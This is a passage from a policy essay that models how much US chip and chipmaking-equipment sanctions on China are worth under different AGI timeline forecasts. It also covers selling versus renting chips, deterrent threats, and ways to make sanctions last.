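With the middle odds, the equipment sanction will probably achieve nothing before AGI, but its expected value is still slightly higher than the chip sanction's, at 0.3 × 22 + 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 months. Most of that value comes from the 30 percent chance of AGI in year 5, when the equipment sanction is close to full strength. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from year 2 to year 5 adds 2.2 months to the equipment sanction's value and subtracts only half a month from the chip sanction's.

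On these inputs, the chip sanction is worth more than the slower measure only if the probability of AGI in year 2 is above roughly 54 to 64 percent, depending on how the remaining probability is split between years 5 and 12. Someone can therefore think AGI in year 2 is more likely than not and still prefer the slower measure.

*Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies similar reasoning to writing a book. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. An equipment sanction at 60/30/10 loses a far larger share, but it can still be worthwhile because its payoff is large if it takes effect in time.

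Ord also breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent believer in early AGI, by US presidential term. Kokotajlo sees a 28 percent chance that AI will first match top human experts at virtually all intellectual work in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Suppose both sanctions start in January 2027, AGI is equally likely at any time within what remains of each term, and AGI arrives in January 2043 if it comes after those three terms. The chip sanction is then worth 4.1 months and the equipment sanction 8.1 months.

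Spreading AGI's possible arrival dates across each period affects the results. If AGI could arrive only at the midpoint of each period, the values would be 5.9 and 12.6 months, because two of those midpoints fall on the dates when the sanctions reach full strength in the formula.

### Four tests of the inputs

| Version | 90/8/2 | 60/30/10 | 10/30/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, as above | 9.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
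| Chips, half-life of 1.5 years | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Chips, with a 6-month backfire in year 12 | 8.9 | 6.6 | −0.7 |
| Chips, gradual climb | 11.3 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Chips, with the risk of US reversal | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Equipment, as above | 2.0 | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| Equipment, gradual climb | 1.2 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| Equipment, with the risk of US reversal | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Halving the chip sanction's half-life reduces the sanction's value by 29 percent at 60/30/10 and by more than half at 10/30/60. Durability therefore affects a smaller share of the value when AGI is near. In months, however, the loss is slightly larger with the earlier dates (2.1 against 1.6) because the sanction was worth more to begin with.

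Enforcement could change the half-life by much more than a factor of two. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that under poor enforcement the United States would have a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while under good enforcement it would have a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond. The group expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028 when it made this case, and it concedes that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s.

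The third row models a backfire, in which the sanction strengthens China's chip industry, by subtracting six months if AGI arrives in year 12. Ord thinks this strengthening could already have happened by 2035. At 60/30/10, the loss has only a 10 percent chance of applying, so it would have to reach 72 months to cancel the sanction's value, compared with about five months at 10/30/60.

A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful, and does little harm, if AGI comes late. That may be true of safety research, but a chip sanction that backfires is an exception, because it helps if AGI comes early and does damage if AGI comes late. The equipment sanction could backfire too, perhaps more severely, since it gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market.

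The formula assumes that each sanction goes from zero to its peak instantly, which is impossible for sanctions on equipment. A country that gets no new compute falls one month further behind every month, so its delay can't jump by 24 months at once unless it also loses chips it already has.

In the "gradual climb" rows, the delay starts from zero at the end of the lag, grows at this maximum speed, and fades only after the peak. The equipment sanction then delays China by 12 months instead of 22 in year 5. At 60/30/10 it falls well behind the chip sanction, so the narrow result there was partly a product of the formula. The rankings at 90/8/2 and 10/30/60 don't change, and the equipment sanction still leads under Kokotajlo's odds, by 7.2 months to 4.1.

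Washington could lift an equipment sanction during the four years it takes to have any effect, and a half-life that starts after that lag misses this risk. The reversal rows use the five- and eight-year half-lives that assume steady enforcement, then multiply each delay by the chance that the sanction is still in place. The record of US measures suggests that this chance is about 44 percent after two years and 13 percent after five for chip sanctions, and 35 percent after five years for equipment sanctions. The rows overstate the loss because they assume that a reversal wipes out the whole effect at once. Even so, they show that whether Washington keeps a sanction in place can matter more than anything China does. At 10/30/60, the risk of reversal cuts the delay from the equipment sanction from 13.8 months to 2.9.

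### When some months are worth more than others

The formula treats a month of delay as equally valuable whenever AGI arrives and however large the delay already is. A weight *w* for each date removes the first of these assumptions:

V = Σ p(T) × w(T) × D(T).

A fast takeoff is one reason to give early dates more weight. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, progress speeds up so much that the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so a three-month lead at the end amounts to half of the total gain.

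If AGI in year 2 would bring a faster takeoff than AGI in year 5 or 12, delay in year 2 should get a larger weight. At 60/30/10, the original chip sanction overtakes the equipment sanction if delay in year 2 counts for only 10 percent more than later delay. At 10/30/60, it would have to count for more than 12 times as much as later delay.

There is also a case for giving later dates more weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each date by its probability and by how much an action could achieve if AGI came then. One rough set of estimates in the paper puts China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage at 10 percent if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 30 percent if by the end of 2035, and 50 percent if by the end of 2045. If the United States is very likely to win an early race anyway, extra months of delay may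 change little, but they could matter more in a later, closer race.

Suppose the value of a month is proportional to China's chance. Interpolating linearly between those estimates gives about 12.5 percent for year 2, 20 percent for year 5 and 36 percent for year 12, counted from January 2027. If year 2 has a weight of 1, the other weights are 1.6 and 2.9. At 60/30/10, the equipment sanction is then worth 14.0 and the chip sanction 8.3, whereas their unweighted values were almost equal. Forethought calls these estimates rough and says that other choices could easily change its conclusions, so the weights only illustrate the direction of the effect.

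A lead may also fail to grow during a takeoff. Parker Whitfill points out that if each of a company's models trains the next, a fast follower could use the latest model to train its successor. The follower would first need access to that model and enough chips to run it.

A delay shorter than some threshold might be worth very little. Abiri questions the strategic value of racing if rivals get the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. Suppose the United States needs at least 12 extra months to do something useful with its lead, such as pausing for safety research. In the original table, the chip sanction doesn't provide that much on any of the three dates, so it's worth nothing however likely AGI is in year 2. The equipment sanction provides at least 12 months in years 5 and 12. Even at 90/8/2, it has a 10 percent chance of providing enough delay, so it now ranks above the chip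 sanction.

In CSIS's view, China can keep up by pooling its chips until a single model needs millions of them. Chip sanctions could then do little to slow China's best developer in year 2 and much more later, rather than fading steadily. Counting the year 2 delay as zero lowers the chip sanction's value at 90/8/2 from 9.0 months to 0.4, below the equipment sanction's 2.0. This applies only to the race to train the first AGI.

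### From months of compute to months of lead

*D* measures delay in compute, which can produce a much smaller delay in models. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leading country. The rest comes from its own research, which hardware sanctions slow most directly. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, cutting the speed of its own research by 25 percent adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate at which knowledge spreads adds 2.9 months.

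These figures allow a rough conversion from compute delay to catch-up time. In the example, research speed grows with the square root of compute, and compute doubles every six months. A 25 percent cut in speed therefore corresponds to a 44 percent cut in compute, which puts the follower's compute about five months behind. That five-month delay would add about a month and a half to the catch-up time. If the same ratio held for larger sanctions, a 12-month delay in compute would add less than four months.

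Gan chose the inputs to match a scenario based partly on one by the AI Futures Project, and did not measure how fast knowledge spreads between the two countries. The example also leaves out any benefit from running more AI workers. Still, it is a good reason not to compare the table's 7.2 months directly with today's gap between American and Chinese models.

Shrinking the value of both sanctions by the same factor doesn't change which is better, but it can change whether either is worth imposing. If Chinese retaliation set American developers back three months before AGI, a chip sanction worth 7.2 months of model lead would still be worthwhile, while one worth 2.2 months would not.

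### Sanctions that move the AGI date

Sanctions could change the odds, which this calculation has so far held fixed whatever the government does. Sullivan and Feldman, in the article that Kritik Bakis reprints, note that policy can influence which AI future arrives, and that Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it would be to catch up. A sanction that convinced Beijing and Washington that they were in a race might lead both to spend more and cut safety work short. Chips that Chinese companies can't buy may also go to American developers, who could then reach AGI sooner. But fewer chips in China also mean fewer experiments there and fewer published ideas for everyone else to use.

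When two sanctions are close in value, a small shift in the odds of each AGI date can change which is worth more. Suppose the equipment sanction moves three percentage points of probability from AGI in year 5 to AGI in year 2, while the chip sanction leaves the odds at 60/30/10. The equipment sanction's value in the original calculation drops from 7.8 months to 7.1, just below the chip sanction's 7.2, because it has raised the chance that AGI arrives too early for the sanction to help.

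Measuring a sanction's value in months of delay also leaves out how much it matters when AGI arrives. Someone who mainly wants more time for safety research could reject a sanction that lengthened the American lead by six months but made AGI arrive a year earlier.

### Counting the years after AGI

D(T) measures the delay on a single day. This suits the goal of having more compute when AGI arrives, but it ignores the benefit of having more AI workers in the years that follow. To count those years, replace D(T) with the average delay over the five years after AGI:

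| Odds | Chip sanction, five-year average | Equipment sanction, five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 90/8/2 | 5.3 months | 13.0 months |
| 60/30/10 | 4.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 10/30/60 | 1.7 months | 12.5 months |

This reverses the clearest result in the original table. At 90/8/2, the chip sanction was worth more than four times as much as the equipment sanction. Now it is worth less than half as much, because the equipment sanction's effects from year 4 onward still have value if AGI arrives in year 2.

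The averages assume that AGI doesn't speed up China's search for substitutes and that the fifth year after AGI matters as much as the first. Both assumptions make the equipment sanction look more valuable. If AGI allowed China to replace foreign machines within two years, most of the sanction's advantage would disappear. The original table is more useful for readers who think the first months after AGI will decide the outcome.

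### Why the values of two sanctions don't add up

With probabilities of 60/30/10 on the three AGI dates, the chip sanction is worth 7.2 months and the equipment sanction 7.8. Imposing both may be worth less than the 15-month sum, because they can hold back some of the same compute. If only the larger delay counts on each date, the two together are worth 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 22 + 0.1 × 12 = 13.5 months. Adding the equipment sanction to an existing chip sanction is then worth 6.3 months.

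Equipment and chip sanctions can also strengthen each other. AI Frontiers argues that the lack of chipmaking tools has kept China a marginal producer of AI chips and led its companies to smuggle them. An equipment sanction therefore delays substitutes for the chips that a chip sanction withholds. The AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if enforcement remains mediocre, and chip independence only in the late 2030s if Washington enforces its rules well and extends them to key equipment and parts. If an equipment sanction lengthened the chip sanction's half-life from three years to five, the chip sanction's value would rise from 7.2 to 8.6 months at 60/30/10 and from 2.9 to 4.7 months at 10/30/60.

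Dropping the chip sanction could reduce the value of the equipment sanction more than any Chinese breakthrough would. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. A country that can import chips on this scale suffers much less from a lack of chipmaking equipment. If unrestricted imports removed three-quarters of the equipment sanction's effect, that sanction would be worth 2.0 months on its own at 60/30/10. The chip sanction would then be worth far more than the equipment sanction, instead of slightly less.

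### Errors that come from using one date

At 60/30/10, the equipment sanction is worth 7.8 months when its value is averaged over the possible AGI dates. A planner who used only the median date, year 2, would value it at zero. The mean date, 3.9 years, also gives zero because it falls just before the lag ends. Using a single date instead of averaging the value over all of them causes the largest error for measures with a long lag.

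Using the most likely year is no better. Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, but Ord notes in the Forethought essay that it gives such AI only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then.

Using two dates can be almost as misleading. ICLE asks whether transformative AI is two or three years away or at least a decade away. This leaves out the years in between, when an equipment sanction is strongest. If the 30 percent probability of AGI in year 5 is split equally between years 2 and 12, the value of the equipment sanction falls from 7.8 months to 3.0, while the value of the chip sanction hardly changes.

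A subtler mistake is to treat the less likely date as impossible. The conclusion of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) depends on the condition in its title being true. Suppose AGI can arrive only in year 2 or year 12, and a chip sanction backfires in the year 12 case, losing six months. The sanction has a positive expected value if the chance of AGI in year 2 exceeds 35 percent. Someone who thinks the later date is nearly twice as likely could still have good reason to keep the sanction.

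A sanction's harms need the same probability weighting as its benefits. With 60/30/10 probabilities, the six-month backfire has a 10% weight, so it reduces the chip sanction's expected 7.2 months by 0.6, to 6.6. Subtracting the full six months would wrongly give 1.2.

It is also easy to forget that the years until AGI are counted from the day the sanction takes effect. AGI in January 2029 would arrive in year 2 for a sanction that takes effect in January 2027, but in year 6 for one in force since October 2022. With the inputs used here, a new equipment sanction would be worth nothing on that date, while the old one would still be causing a delay of about 20 months.

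## Whether to impose sanctions now or keep them in reserve

If a sanction starts to weaken soon after it takes effect, a government might do better to save it. Washington could sell China chips for now, let Chinese developers get used to American hardware and software, and stop the sales when AGI is close or a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. The sanction would then not yet have weakened when it mattered most, and American companies would have earned money in the meantime.

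### The case for keeping China dependent

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the best-known version of this argument in July 2025, when the administration promised licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* quotes him as wanting to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and everything that runs on them. Developers who have built their systems on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, face months of extra work if they move to Huawei's chips. Each Nvidia sale may also take a sale from Huawei, leaving it with less money for research and fewer customers to find faults in its chips.

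In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, Ben Thompson proposes letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei use TSMC's factories again, while closing the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking equipment. Huawei would then order less from SMIC, and China would again need the factories in Taiwan that a war would probably destroy.

Thompson admits that this would "unleash" Chinese AI. But he thinks successful sanctions are dangerous too. Beijing has had good reason to put off moving against Taiwan, because its relative strength grows every year. If the United States were about to build AI that mattered in war, and China couldn't, Beijing would have a reason to do so sooner.

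Chinese AI developers depend on American chips today, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that they could not keep up without American help. But critics doubt that selling more chips would make the dependence last, or that Washington could make much use of it.

### Why a sold chip gives little hold over its buyer

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), a commentary in Just Security, compares an AI chip to a generator. A power company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, but a generator's maker can't control it once it is running, and the owner can later add a different brand. Similarly, a Chinese company can buy Nvidia chips today, run its own software on them, and gradually mix in Huawei chips.

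CNAS also points out that American developers have already reduced their reliance on Nvidia. Anthropic moved much of its training to Amazon's chips, and Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's own. CNAS argues that if they could switch without any political pressure, Chinese developers can too. This somewhat overstates how easily Chinese developers could switch, because Amazon and Google have their chips made at TSMC, whereas a Chinese developer that leaves Nvidia has to accept slower chips that are hard to get.

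Still, Beijing is pushing companies to switch to Chinese chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that the government has told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials have also told developers to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. Bresnick describes this as a hedge, in which China takes what foreign computing power it can get while building up its own industry.

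According to Rhodium Group, Huawei first made HarmonyOS, the operating system on its phones, compatible with Android apps, which gave developers time to write new versions, and then dropped Android altogether in 2024. It is now taking a similar approach with AI chips by working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips.

Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives an older example from the payments industry. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market even though the local network, UnionPay, was worse. They accepted years of bad service to build a strong domestic company. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in China in 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up. Brookings opposes wider chip controls and CNAS favors strict ones, but they agree that Beijing won't let its companies depend on a supplier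 that Washington can cut off.

The dependence strategy also works best if the target doesn't know about it, but Cabinet members have explained it in public. Rhodium Group thinks talk of addiction only strengthens the officials in Beijing who want self-reliance.

One argument for selling now is that China has yet to buy most of the chips it will run in two years, so a cut-off could still hurt it after a year of open sales. But this holds only if Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips and hadn't stockpiled them before the cut-off. *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025), a letter to the editor in The Wall Street Journal, discusses a warning from two former US officials that sales would turn "scarcity into stockpiles".

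### Sale, small batches, a fixed gap or rental

The way Washington supplies computing power affects how much it can later withdraw. Suppose it agrees to provide 1 million H100-equivalents over a year, then changes its mind after six months.

| Form of supply | What China keeps after the cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale, delivered at the start | 1 million | Leaves only future sales to withhold |
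| Ten equal batches over the year | 500,000 | Beijing can refuse the chips |
| Older chips only, delivered at the start | 1 million | Buyers can make up for quality with quantity |
| Rental | None, once the notice period ends | Models already trained stay with the customer |

Large-scale sales to China would quickly shrink the American lead in AI compute. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined the B30A, a chip that Nvidia reportedly planned to offer China with half the performance of its best chip at about half the price. A Chinese developer would need twice as many chips, but its training cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than an American one. The institute estimated that with a ban and some smuggling, the United States would obtain about 12 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. If B30A sales to China matched China's pre-2022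 share of Nvidia's sales, the ratio would fall to 4. The institute's headline comparison starts from a ratio of 31, which assumes no smuggling.

A few days after President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* for approving the chips in small batches. An export license can specify the number of chips and an expiry date, and officials can revoke it at any time. Washington could therefore approve one batch and withhold the next until Beijing delivered something in return, such as rare earths. It had just done something similar in the Middle East. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of chips, and six months later the Commerce Department approved 35,000.

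On this view, selling China several million H200s would do a lot of harm, but a few hundred thousand would do little, partly because they would replace chips that Chinese companies would have smuggled or rented anyway. The Commerce Department eventually approved 879,000, but Beijing kept nearly all of them out. Washington can't use chip sales as leverage if China has decided to do without the chips, and so far the batches have gained it very little.

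A fixed gap would let China buy good chips, but never the newest ones. There are two ways to set the gap, and they create very different incentives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would be open to selling Nvidia's best chips after a delay, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. Such a delay ties the limit to American progress. The limit could instead follow Chinese progress, on what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", with Nvidia allowed to sell better chips whenever Huawei makes better ones. The sliding scale is meant to keep Huawei from having the market to itself.

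Rhodium Group objects that a sliding scale rewards China for improving its chips. Each time Huawei advances, Chinese developers get a better Huawei chip, and Washington must also allow exports of a better American one. A gap measured from the best American chips avoids this, although it may leave Nvidia selling chips that Huawei can already match. Neither kind of gap limits how many chips China buys, and the B30A figures show that buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them at little extra cost. Either gap would therefore need a limit on volume to preserve much of a lead.

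Renting out chips, rather than selling them, leaves Washington with the most access to withdraw later. The CNAS commentary recommends rental for lasting influence, and AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that renting out chips in American data centers could bring at least as much economic benefit as exporting them. The November 2026 rule on remote access is the first big test of how easily rented access can be revoked. The National Law Review notes that the rule can cover chips already installed in a foreign data center if the operator begins using them for Chinese customers. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS will decide on licenses case by case, so officials could approve some customers and refuse others, or tighten the terms later.

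But a company that has trained a model on rented chips can copy the model home and run it there even after losing access to those chips. Renting also gives leverage only over companies that have no other chips to use. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which will soften the loss of rented ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other smaller developers are much more exposed, since they need to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

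### What waiting is worth

The valuation formula also applies to the choice between imposing sanctions now and imposing them later. The table gives the expected months of delay when AGI arrives for the same chip sanction as before, assuming a 60% chance that AGI arrives in year 2, 30% in year 5 and 10% in year 12.

| Sanction takes effect | If erosion starts with the sanction | If erosion runs regardless |
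|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| In one year | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| In two years | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In the middle column, China starts looking for substitutes only when the sanction takes effect. In that case, waiting a year helps, because if AGI arrives in year 2, the sanction's effect is still the full 12 months instead of 9.5. Waiting two years is a very bad choice, because the sanction would have had no effect by year 2, the most likely date for AGI.

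In the right-hand column, China builds substitutes whether or not Washington imposes sanctions. Waiting a year then gains nothing, and waiting a second year loses almost all of the sanctions' value. Most of the evidence supports this case. China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and Bresnick thinks strict controls would now add little to an effort that China would make anyway. Smuggling and renting depend more on what Washington does, since buyers have no reason to smuggle chips they can buy legally. The truth is probably between the two columns, but closer to the right-hand one.

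Even the gain of 1.9 months in the middle column depends on the formula's sudden jump to the peak. With the more realistic gradual climb, acting now is worth 9.1 months, waiting one year 2.4 and waiting two years 3.0. Waiting a year then loses most of the value, because the sanction has only just begun to take effect when AGI arrives in year 2.

Waiting looks much better if a government can see AGI coming and hold the sanction back until then. Under the original formula, the sanction is at its 12-month peak when AGI arrives, whatever the date, if the government gets at least a year's notice, and has achieved nothing by then if it gets less. So waiting is worth 12 months times the chance of a timely warning, and beats acting now if that chance is above 60 percent. With the gradual climb, the warning must come two years ahead, and the chance of getting it must be above 76 percent.

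Either figure would be hard to defend as likely, because forecasters who study the same data still disagree by years. Any sign clear enough to persuade the US government to impose sanctions would also be visible to the Chinese government, and Chinese companies would rush to buy chips.

Chinese companies don't have to buy far ahead to cancel the benefit of waiting. In the most favorable case, the gain of 1.9 months disappears if they use the extra year to get about two months ahead of their normal purchases. If the installed stock grows 2.5-fold a year, two months of growth adds about 16 percent. Using the Institute for Progress's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly 750,000, fewer than the H200-class chips that Washington has already approved.

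The government might also never act. A president who plans to impose a sanction next year may want a trade deal by then or have left office. If the chance that the government never acts is more than about one in five, the expected value of waiting a year falls below 7.2 months even in the most favorable case.

Slow sanctions are less suitable to hold in reserve. With the gradual climb, the equipment sanction is worth 5.0 months if it takes effect now but only 1.6 if it takes effect in a year, because it would then be too late to matter if AGI arrives in year 5, as it already is if AGI arrives in year 2. A government that wants a sanction in reserve should choose one that works within months, such as a ban on renting.

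### Threats that Beijing would believe and feel in time

Unlike a delayed sanction, a threatened sanction is one the government hopes never to impose. Washington might promise to cut off chips only if China attacks Taiwan. To deter an attack, the threat has to put at risk something Beijing would otherwise keep.

Imposing sanctions in peacetime arguably uses up the threat of sanctions as a deterrent to war. alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that severe trade restrictions usually fall on pariah states, and that fear of becoming one discourages governments from starting wars. If China already faces such restrictions while at peace, it has less to lose by attacking. This is right for chips, but China would still have the rest of its foreign trade to lose, which is worth far more.

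In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. It traced chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modeled both a crisis in Taiwan and a separation of the two countries' supply chains. The estimate covers semiconductors in general, so it is weak evidence about AI developers in particular. The imbalance is smaller in an Insurance Journal (2026) estimate of the total cost of a war over Taiwan, which puts first-year losses at 11 percent of GDP for China and 6.6 percent for the United States.

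Much of that loss would come whether or not Washington threatened sanctions. A war would probably stop TSMC's factories, and then nobody could buy their chips, so an American threat to withhold them adds almost nothing. Threatening sanctions adds something only where supply would survive the war, as with chips for rent in Malaysia, memory from South Korea, or the engineers who service foreign machines in Chinese factories.

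Thompson's plan has the advantage of not depending on anyone keeping a promise. If China needed TSMC, an attack would itself damage China, and capturing the factories wouldn't easily prevent that. War on the Rocks argues that an invasion would make sense if TSMC could produce advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, but that its reliance on foreign suppliers helps make an invasion self-defeating. However, Beijing would first have to accept dependence on TSMC, and its treatment of the H200 suggests that it won't.

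Timing matters as much for threats as for sanctions, but the relevant forecast of AGI is Beijing's. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an even chance that Washington would follow through. If they expect AGI in two years, the threatened chip sanction carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 9.5, or about 5 months. The threatened equipment sanction carries none, however firmly they believe in it, because it would have no effect for four years. If they expect AGI in five years, the expected loss is 11 months for the equipment sanction and about 2 for the chip sanction.

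A state sure of AGI within two years would have little reason to fear a sanction that works slowly, such as one on chipmaking equipment, unless it also cared about its computing power in the years after. A less certain state would fear it somewhat. According to Brookings, Chinese officials care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about racing to AGI. If that is right, threats to cut off chipmaking equipment may worry them more than they would worry an American who expects AGI in 2028.

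Beijing may not believe the threat. After Washington reversed itself on the H20, officials said they had always meant the restriction as a bargaining chip. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back restrictions on the cloud company Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials hesitate to restrict one company during a truce, Beijing may doubt that they would cut off everything in a war. But the administration issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi, which is some evidence of resolve.

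A threat also needs a believable promise to withhold the sanction if the target complies. Each new restriction in peacetime weakens that promise and gives Chinese companies another reason to prepare for a complete cut-off. Their preparations make the cut-off less frightening.

### Choices that make a sanction last

When a government has several measures ready, those that work quickly should take effect first, with as little notice as possible. Restricting chip sales or renting limits the buying that would otherwise follow news of the next rule. The slower measures should follow immediately, without waiting for proof that the quick ones have worked, because each year of delay greatly reduces their value.

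A sanction also needs limits that change with the technology. Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place" because it held China to a fixed level of chip performance. Once Huawei can match that level, the limit costs Nvidia sales without denying China anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which sets a fixed threshold for training computation and has no formula for raising it. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years. A chip limit tied to the best American chip, with a yearly update and a cap on volume, would avoid both this problem and the perverse reward in the sliding scale.

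Sanctions need allies' cooperation, particularly on equipment. Phillips-Robins warns that selling H200s undermines years of American pressure on Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which accepted losses because Washington told them the restrictions were vital. A proposal to stop all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the best that China can still buy from ASML, would need Dutch agreement. A Senate bill would compel allies to match American rules. That might get results sooner, but Chatham House sees inconsistent American policy as a reason for other countries to rely less on American technology, and compulsion could lead them to rely on it even less.

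*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, predicts that controls on China will weaken over time in any case. Location checks on chips could slow this by making smuggling harder. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory.

A more ambitious idea would remove the generator problem. Ansari describes chips with a usage allowance that runs down as they calculate. Once the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until someone renews it, so a seller could cut off a chip years after delivering it. But such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late to help if AGI arrives this decade. China would also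 have strong reason to refuse them.

Finally, Congress can write a sanction into law. This matters more for the remote-access rule than for most, because its legal basis could be challenged. It is also an interim rule, open for comment until January 19, 2027. Other bills would let Congress review licenses for advanced chips, which would make it harder for a president to trade the licenses away.

Making the chip sanction harder to reverse could greatly increase its value. With a five-year half-life and the odds used above, the sanction is worth 8.6 months if Washington never loosens it and 3.0 if it faces the same yearly risk of reversal as past measures. Halving that risk would raise the value to 4.9 months. That gain is as large as the most a year of waiting could add. But a president who can't lift the sanction has one less thing to offer in trade talks. The trade truce is close to expiring,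 and in *The chip war's next battleground*, Miller describes both governments as searching supply chains for advantages to use against each other.
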